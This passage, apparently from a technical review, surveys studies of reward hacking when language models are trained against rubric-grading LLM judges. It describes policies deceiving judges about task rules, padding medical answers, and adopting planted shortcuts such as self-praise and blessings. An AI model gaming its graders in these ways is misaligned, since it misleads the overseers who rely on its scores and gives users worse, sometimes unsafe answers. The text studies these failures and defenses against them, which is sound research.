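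The team then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up gaming it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while those from GPT-OSS-120B fell. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and began falling later, but they still fell.

Liu and colleagues also gave the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics, but the policies still gamed it much as before. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the judge received these rubrics both during its own training and while it graded the policies. Its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers increased from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

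With reasoning judges, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, and they rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the policy the researchers examined most closely, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. In the 100 examples they inspected, it consistently wrote text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the answer was. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this behavior did not help. The same policy also beat a Google model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

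Judges that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens led to more severe gaming, as measured by GPT-OSS-120B, than those that reasoned for 200, and the policies with the highest scores came from judges that used nearly 1,000. Policies gamed judges that had learned to reason without imitating GPT-OSS-120B in the ordinary way, scoring high with the training judge and low with GPT-OSS-120B. One possible explanation is that a close imitation of a model shares its weaknesses, so a trick learned against the imitation also works on the original. If so, a reference judge that resembles the training judge can give a gamed policy high scores.

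The result also limits what one can conclude from the Scale AI runs with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, because these policies learned to deceive that same model. The Scale AI runs ended before step 500. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, but a flat exploitation rate over a run of that length does not show that the judge would withstand longer training.

### Policies that grade themselves

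Some developers use the policy itself, or a copy of it, as the training judge. This is inexpensive, and developers of the most advanced models may have no stronger judge. It can work because checking an answer against a rubric is easier than writing the answer without seeing the rubric.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train models to write research plans. They had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for each goal. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote a plan for a goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded it. The copy tended to be lenient, so the team instructed it to list the plan's weaknesses before it judged any criterion. This brought its verdicts closer to those of stronger judges.

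The copy's scores kept rising during training, but from about step 120 the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace. Goel and colleagues noticed that later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the copy to score them too highly. The copy also rated the plans as more efficient in cost and effort as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient.

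The team therefore used the version from step 100 and had 25 machine-learning experts compare its plans with those of the original model. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. But like Claude Sonnet 4, they found feasibility to be the weak spot, rating the new plans more feasible in only 36% of cases. Self-grading improved the plans overall, but the team could not have used the training judge's scores alone to decide when to stop, and those scores did not reveal the feasibility problem.

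In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group let the judge change along with the policy. They trained Qwen3-32B on the 4,000 easier HealthBench prompts, and at each step the current version of the model graded its own answers. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500. In an otherwise similar run with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the score reached 0.446.

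When a model judges its own answers during training, lenient verdicts would benefit the policy. GRPO directly rewards only the answers, however, and Ye and colleagues found no loss of grading ability in such a model. On HealthBench's collection of physician-graded answers, it agreed with the physicians about as well after training as before. That collection does not include the policy's own later answers, which are the most likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

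Qwen3-32B was a lenient judge even before training, when it gave its own answers on HealthBench-Hard a score of 0.288, almost double the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi-K2, another open model, gave them 0.250. The large gain under GPT-4.1 shows that training did more than exploit this leniency. But the policy was trained and tested on rubrics from the same benchmark, and the team reports no comparison of the answers by people or by judges without a rubric. Scores for communication quality fell as the answers grew longer and less readable. The experiments cover only medicine.

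### How far to trust the reference panel

The exploitation rates in the Scale AI study depend on verdicts from a panel of language models. To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with about 3,200 from medical experts and a similar number from science experts. The panel's unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 score, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100, of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 76.3 and 74.5 for GPT-4o-mini.

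The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The panel may therefore be wrong when it rejects a criterion that this judge credits, and some of the 15–28% of new credits that count as exploitation under the strong judge may be correct. The weak judge's rates are less doubtful because the experts also found that judge less accurate. The comparison is limited because the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against any of these judges.

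Three models that agree also provide less evidence than three independent graders would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. A panel may also agree less with people when it judges the overall quality of long answers. In the research-plan study, agreement between the majority vote of three frontier models and the experts' consensus was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

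The Scale AI team could do only one training run per setting. Their error bars reflect the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training, which can give different results in two runs with identical settings. The rise in exploitation under the weak judge appeared in both fields and at three model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The flat rate under the strong judge appeared in only two runs, one in each field, both with the smallest policy.

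## Worse answers that satisfy the rubric

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward a bad answer, because the rubric might not cover what is wrong with it. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with the strong judge, where exploitation was lowest. They collected answers to 500 prompts from both the untrained model and the fully trained policy. The panel of three frontier models then compared each pair twice, once using the rubric and once judging overall quality without it.

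The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of the prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without it. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a winner. The same three models gave both verdicts, so a difference in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

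The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality and overall:

| Rating without a rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

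The trained policy's answers covered more but were worse on everything else. These ratings depend partly on the judges' instructions, which told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any. Judges with different instructions might penalize padding less. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences.

A stronger training judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

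### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave out too many of the faults an answer can have. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria for things an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria for things it should avoid, such as false statements, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. Almost half of the total weight was on specific statements the answer had to make.

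This imbalance is difficult to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble. An answer that meets all five fever criteria and then recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol still earns 13/13.

The policy's answers changed in line with the weights. They met 42.5% of the "include" criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet many of these criteria with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor.

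Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. To see whether these changes were correlated, the team compared answers to the same prompt with one another at eight points in training. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading, because answers to hard prompts both meet fewer criteria and contain more errors.

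Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more "include" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, not from a higher error rate. Meeting "avoid" criteria was not correlated with length.

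Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so they cannot show that the missing penalties caused the decline.

Their results on HealthBench don't settle the matter either. "Avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight there, and the reversal was weaker. The rubric-free judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the rubric-based and rubric-free verdicts agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% on the RubricHub prompts. The researchers link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But they trained the policy on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, and the rubric-free judges see no rubric, so the smaller fall in those judges' ratings must have another cause, such as the kind of question HealthBench contains.

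### Points that make up for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how the reward adds up the verdicts. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In the fever example, answer B loses five points by omitting the emergency advice but still matches answer A's 8/13, because it gains five points from advice on fluids, advice on taking the temperature and a clear layout.

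When the reward is a sum of rubric criteria, each criterion adds a fixed amount, however difficult it is to meet. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink fluids takes almost none. The sum gives a policy no incentive to favor the difficult criterion over an easy one of equal weight. The paper presents this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what training will do.

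To test it, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with the usual weighted sum, then scored its answers to HealthBench's questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician consensus criteria, which concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different model family than the training judge, graded both. Its agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria had an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

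Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's 10,890-character reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. A rubric that lists useful advice could still give this reply a high score.

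### All-or-nothing groups

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. A language model forms the groups once, before training, and the training algorithm stays the same.

Suppose the fever rubric has two groups. The first contains the emergency advice and the question about the baby's age, with a combined weight of 8. The second contains fluids, temperature and layout, with a combined weight of 5.

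| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care and age (8) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fluids, temperature and layout (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward with groups** | 8/13 | 5/13 | 0/13 | 13/13 |
| **Reward as a weighted sum** | 8/13 | 8/13 | 3/13 | 13/13 |
| **Advantage with groups** | +0.32 | −0.32 | −1.38 | +1.38 |

Answer A still scores 8/13, but B drops to 5/13 because it no longer gets points for asking the baby's age. The two answers had the same advantage before, but now training reinforces A and discourages B.

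Grouping also changes which criteria are worth learning. If an answer's chances of meeting the different criteria are independent, the value of improving on one of them is

(group's share of the total weight) × (chance that the answer meets the rest of the group)

Suppose the policy gives the emergency advice in 20% of its answers and asks the baby's age in 90%. In a weighted sum, the value of improving is 5/13 for the emergency advice and 3/13 for the age. When the two criteria are grouped, the value rises to 8/13 × 0.9, or 7.2/13, for the emergency advice and falls to 8/13 × 0.2, or 1.6/13, for the age. Improving on the difficult criterion now raises the reward more because the answers nearly always meet the easy one.

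Grouping criteria can be crude. Most people would give at least 12 of the 13 points to an answer that meets every criterion except the one about the baby's age. That answer earns 10/13 in the weighted sum but 5/13 with groups, the same as answer B, which omits the emergency advice.

ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, which describes a fault that cancels all of the group's credit. In the fever example, the first group's clause might cancel the credit if the emergency advice comes only after pages of other material. Without the clause, an answer could place the advice that late and still earn all 8 points. The clause adds a penalty that the original rubric omitted, so the full method addresses both explanations.

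A high score in one group can still make up for a failure in another, even though criteria within the same group cannot make up for each other. The paper gives the example of a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turns the 32 original criteria into four groups with a total weight of 233. Recognizing the emergency has a weight of 59, and explaining the possible causes has a weight of 118. An answer that fails to recognize the emergency could still earn 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%.

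Other researchers have proposed stricter or more detailed rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a score of zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. If the emergency advice were essential, both B and C would score zero. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead represents the dependencies between criteria as a graph and adjusts each criterion's score accordingly. For example, an answer that recommended the wrong medicine might get little credit for explaining its dose. This is more precise than grouping, but a person or model must identify the dependencies.

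### Editing answers before training

If the weighted sum encourages padding, its effect should be measurable before any training takes place. The researchers behind ProRubric edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. They compared the weighted sum with ProRubric and with a simpler version that puts the original criteria into the same groups, without rewording them or adding failure clauses. The figures are average changes on a scale of 100:

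| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

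Under the weighted sum, removing an answer's most important advice and adding the name of one item could raise its score by more than six points. Adding a needless test made almost no difference to the score. Grouping removed the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric's failure clauses penalized the needless test.

However, grouping did not increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. Deleting it lowered the reward by 0.9 points with the sum and 0.8 with the groups, both smaller than the effect of rewording alone. This may be because many answers already failed another criterion in the same group and so had no credit left to lose. Before training, then, grouping mainly reduced the reward for superficial additions.

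### What moved appropriateness and what did not

The paper then trained Qwen3-4B under a range of other conditions to see which of them would prevent the fall. All the trained results here are averages of three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
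| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. Excess length could still be part of the problem, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. In a separate test, with both policies limited to 2,048 tokens, ProRubric's policy beat the one trained on the weighted sum in 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner.

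Adjusting the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicate or formatting criteria, and deducted a little for unnecessary tests. But each critical criterion still counted separately, so an answer could miss some and make up the points on other criteria.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. Weaker penalties left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had a similar effect with reward models. Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty gave a better compromise than either alone, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5.

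The damage came from letting a policy search for high rubric scores by itself, and the training data do not seem to be at fault. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate ready-made answers from RubricHub, each the best of six according to its rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Answers can therefore score high on a rubric and still be appropriate. The model trained this way also matched ProRubric on HealthBench, although it did worse on multiple-choice tests in medicine and science.

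The paper's check on the judge is less conclusive. A different evaluation judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the policies in nearly the same order. It scored the untrained model at 33.7, the weighted-sum policy at 14.4 and ProRubric at 20.3, with the simple groups slightly ahead of ProRubric at 22.4. But every policy had trained with the same judge, Doubao-mini, so this test provides little evidence about errors during training.

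Such errors may have contributed to the fall in appropriateness, in addition to the compensation that the paper emphasizes. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, on the physicians' criteria. Doubao-lite credited 27.5% of the criteria when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not for the untrained model, compared with 44–46% for the policies trained on the weighted sum. Some of the trained policies' answers may therefore have exploited the judge's leniency.

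Changing only how the reward combines the criteria made a consistent difference. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, about a third. Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall grade recovered 10.7, almost as much as ProRubric. This method, which has no groups or failure clauses, also worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues in 2025. ProRubric performed about as well when each group could earn partial credit. The improvement may therefore come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from requiring an answer to meet all of them.

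### An early fall, mostly in medicine

Appropriateness fell early in training. In a repeat of the medical runs, the score under the weighted sum dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. ProRubric's grouping slowed the decline but did not stop it, with scores of 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end of the run.

The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the four fields, they used a different measure of appropriateness, based on four general criteria. An answer should address the main request first, suit the user's situation, include only useful material, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the average change on this measure and how often rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum. The percentages exclude ties and cases in which a judge's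 choice changed when the answers swapped places.

| Field | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but repetitive. At most 1% of those that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed its own test for including only useful material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently weighted the additional content more heavily than the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A rubric-free verdict can thus depend on the judge, even when both judges see the same answers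 and instructions.

Differences between the fields' rubrics partly explain the pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but did not raise it in science. Many science criteria require a derivation, which a policy cannot fake by mentioning a term. Adding correct, relevant but unrequested material raised the reward in every field, from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine. In science, a policy could therefore still gain by writing too much if the content had some substance.

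Writing does not fit this account. The reward for unrequested material was 18.9 points in writing, more than in science or dialogue, yet appropriateness improved. Extra material may do less harm in a story or an essay than in a reply to a worried parent, or the untrained model may have written too little. The paper leaves the question open. Each field has its own tasks and its own kind of rubric, so four fields are too few to separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the rubrics.

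The benefits of grouping also varied between domains. In dialogue, grouping the original criteria recovered the entire loss in the one run that tested it. In science, neither this grouping nor a single overall grade recovered more than 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. ProRubric also rewrites the criteria, so its advantage in science cannot come from grouping alone.

### How far each explanation goes

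Omission and compensation each account for part of the medical result. Changing only how the reward combines the criteria recovered roughly a third of the lost appropriateness, which shows that the weighted sum causes some of the loss. But ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and its answers are still more than three times as long.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an additional experiment that supports the omission account more than the paper's argument suggests. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Under an ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, appropriateness rose to 43.1. Coverage did not fall in either case. The two gains nearly add up, so filling a gap in the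 rubric and changing how it is scored seem to help in different ways.

The researchers do not count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. It may also be cruder than its wording implies. It mainly discouraged extra material and did little to protect the central advice. The training judge marked it as unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, rising to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric but only to 57.1% when they deleted the most important sentence.

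*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested remedies for both problems. It used the same policy model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues but a different training judge. After training on the standard weighted sum, the policy won only 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model. Increasing the weight of "avoid" criteria raised this win rate to 8.5%. Instead adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, raised it to 4.3%.

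These small gains suggest that adding a few more penalties to a weighted sum would not solve the problem. They seem to conflict with the benefit of the single criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but the studies measured different things, and the criteria's weights may also matter. The single criterion carried between a sixth and a third of each rubric's total weight, while two ordinary criteria would count for much less in a medical rubric with more than 30 others.

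Ryu and colleagues had more success with a reward that treats bad content as a separate measure. Their method, FORK, divides an answer into units of about one sentence each. A judge decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to the rubric to be necessary. Precision is the share of units that pass both tests. Several sentences that address the same criterion split the credit for it, so repetition lowers precision. In its basic form, the reward is the harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage:

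Reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The harmonic mean of coverage and precision is low when either is low, so an answer cannot make up for many useless or false points by including many useful ones. An answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

The policy trained this way won 68.0% of its comparisons with the untrained model. Its answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 under the weighted sum, and its coverage was only slightly lower (32.5 against 35.7). When the team used an ordinary average of the same two measures, coverage fell to 26.2 while precision rose slightly. Even with the missing penalty added, the policy had started to make up for missing content by being concise. The team reports no rubric-free win rate for the ordinary average, so it is unclear how much the harmonic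 mean contributed to the 68.0%.

FORK also had an advantage in this test because its reward favors necessary, accurate content, and the rubric-free judge's instructions, which came from Mahmoud and colleagues, emphasized conciseness and factual accuracy. The policy did even better under another set of instructions, winning 84.8% of comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt. But GPT-5.4 was the judge both times, and the disagreement in science shows how much the choice of model judge can matter. None of the three studies had doctors compare answers from before and after training.

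## Which shortcuts a policy finds, and how soon

Weak judges and incomplete rubrics leave a policy many ways to earn undeserved credit, but it exploits only some of them in any one run. It may start using one shortcut within 70 steps and another only after 450.

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the policy uses it in at least one of its sampled answers and the judge rewards that answer more than the rest of the group. Suppose a judge gives extra credit to any reply about the feverish baby that ends with a blessing. This has no effect on the update if none of the group's answers ends with one, and the extra credit cancels out if they all do.

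Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward gaming depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward, which developers usually blame. Even a reward full of loopholes doesn't guarantee gaming. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less gaming than the researchers had expected. They suspect that when the Qwen 3 models they trained learn to cheat on one problem, they tend not to apply this to others.

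### A clean judge with one added weakness

To know which weakness a policy was exploiting, Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, built a training environment called CHERRL, in which they added a known bias to the reward. Two judges read every answer. One applies the rubric and gives a clean score, while the other looks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it does not. The policy trains on

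R = clean score + α × bias bonus

where α sets the size of the bonus and equals 0.5 in the main experiments.

In the fever example, suppose that answer C, the worst of the four, ends with a blessing that earns the bonus:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Bonus | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
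| Advantage without the bonus | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| **Advantage with the bonus** | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.06 | +1.65 |

Training now barely discourages C and pushes the policy away from A and B, which are both better answers. Adding the same blessing to A would have raised its reward to 1.12, above that of the perfect answer D.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. In each run, the judge was biased toward one of four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise (which had already appeared in uncontrolled runs) or a fixed three-part structure. They tested each bias on both datasets, which made eight settings.

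The clean score excludes the added bias, but weaknesses in the judge that produces it, Qwen3.5-27B, may still affect it. To check the judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When gaming begins

Wang and colleagues use two signals to date the onset of gaming. The first is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. The bonus is either 0 or 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of all answers earned it. The second is the share of high-scoring answers, those with a reward of at least 0.99, that contain the shortcut. They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the first step at which each exceeded its threshold. To avoid depending on one arbitrary pair of thresholds, they repeated this with 12 pairs and took the most frequent result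 as the onset.

Using the second signal alone could date the onset too early. An answer that gets the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, compared with 0.99 for one that doesn't, so a shortcut could dominate the high-scoring answers while it was still rare overall. The first signal helps prevent this error because it covers every answer.

The policy gamed the reward in six of the eight settings. The gaming began as early as step 68, with blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, with self-praise in instruction following. In five of the six runs, the onset varied by at most 46 steps across the 12 pairs of thresholds. In the sixth, where the shortcut was a fixed structure, it varied by 142 steps because the shortcut spread gradually.

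In the other two settings, the policy did not adopt the rewarded feature, which was blessings in instruction following and a fixed structure in medicine. The researchers suspect that these features are too rare in ordinary answers to such prompts. The bonus was half a point in all eight settings, so the difference must come from what the policy tends to write.

The gaming also lowered scores on separate tests of the skill being trained. Policies trained on VerInstruct took IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, and those trained on medical prompts took HealthBench:

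| Reward during training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed structure | 27.3 | not gamed |
| Bonus for blessings | not gamed | 43.2 |

In instruction following, all three policies that gamed the reward ended up worse than the untrained model. In medicine, only the self-praising policy did, and the other two kept part of their gain from training. Self-praise did the most damage, even though it was the last shortcut to appear on both datasets.

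A general benchmark could have hidden the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, while the policy trained on the clean score scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

### Shortcuts that accompany good answers

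Some shortcuts appear hundreds of steps before others. To explain this, Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon the policy finds a bias (its discoverability) from how fast the shortcut spreads afterwards (its exploitability). They propose that a policy finds a shortcut sooner if the shortcut tends to occur in answers that are already good, because the update reinforces the whole answer.

They measure this association with an odds ratio, using answers from the first 60 steps, before gaming had begun in any run. An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose 400 early answers divide as follows:

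| | With self-praise | Without self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 10 | 190 |
| Unsuccessful | 18 | 182 |

The odds of self-praise are 10/190, or 0.053, among successful answers and 18/182, or 0.099, among unsuccessful ones. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.53. A ratio of 1 would mean self-praise was equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 would mean it was more common in successful answers.

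The six gamed settings had these odds ratios and onsets:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

Shortcuts with higher odds ratios mostly appeared earlier. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.83, where −1 would be a perfectly inverse order. But this is based on six runs of one small model, and both low ratios are for self-praise, which may have appeared late for some other reason. None of the ratios is far above 1. The early shortcuts were roughly unrelated to success, so the quality of the answers containing them can't have reinforced them much.

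The inverse relation did not hold when the researchers repeated two of the settings with a smaller bonus (α = 0.3) and a larger one (α = 1.0), although they report that it did. With the smaller bonus, the fixed structure in instruction following had a higher odds ratio than the particular words in medicine (0.88 against 0.79) but a later onset (step 316 against step 133). The same was true with the larger bonus (0.95 against 0.87, and step 262 against step 70).

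The size of the bonus is another reason for doubt. In the example with 400 answers, 36% of those with self-praise succeed, compared with 51% of the others. Even if success were worth a whole point, answers with self-praise would lose only about 0.15 points on average from their lower success rate, and they gain a bonus of 0.5. Training should therefore reinforce almost any self-praise from the start. A delay of more than 450 steps suggests that the policy rarely wrote any. The odds ratio doesn't measure how often a shortcut appears, so it can be the same for one found in 7% of answers and one found in 0.07%.

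### Why a shortcut can lie dormant

There is some theoretical support for the idea that association matters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a simpler kind of training in which a fixed checker either accepts or rejects each answer. They divide answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). The share of wrong answers among all accepted ones, q, grows when

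(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G is the direction of parameter change that makes correct answers more likely, and s_H and s_N are the corresponding directions for the other two groups.

The first term, called leakage, is positive when a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. This resembles the association that CHERRL's odds ratio measures, but leakage describes the effect of an update, whereas the odds ratio measures only co-occurrence. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q as long as the directions stay the same, because accepted errors, once common, make up much of what training reinforces.

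If the leakage were −0.1 and the squared distance in the second term were 1, accepted errors would become less common while they made up less than 10% of accepted answers, and more common above that. A shortcut could then stay rare for a long time and spread quickly once chance or some other change in the policy made it common enough. The derivation assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer and that updates contain no random noise. The directions also change as the policy learns, so the condition holds only at the moment one evaluates it.

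### How fast a shortcut spreads

In five of CHERRL's six gamed runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the run with the fixed-structure shortcut. Wang and colleagues suspected that this pattern was difficult for Qwen3-4B to write, so they asked the untrained model to produce each shortcut in 300 trials. It succeeded in 66% of trials with the fixed structure, compared with 95% for self-praise, 98.7% for blessings and 100% for particular words.

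Results with three bonus sizes support this explanation. At every size, the fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, while the particular words in medicine went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A larger bonus brought the onset forward, from step 133 to step 70 for the particular words, but did not make the difficult pattern easy to write. Only one of the four shortcuts was difficult, so the evidence for this limit on exploitability comes from a single comparison.

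Qwen3-4B could praise itself in 95% of trials when asked, but it took more than 450 training steps to start using this shortcut regularly. To predict when a policy will find a shortcut, developers need to know how often it uses the shortcut without being asked.

### Counting rewarded shortcuts before training

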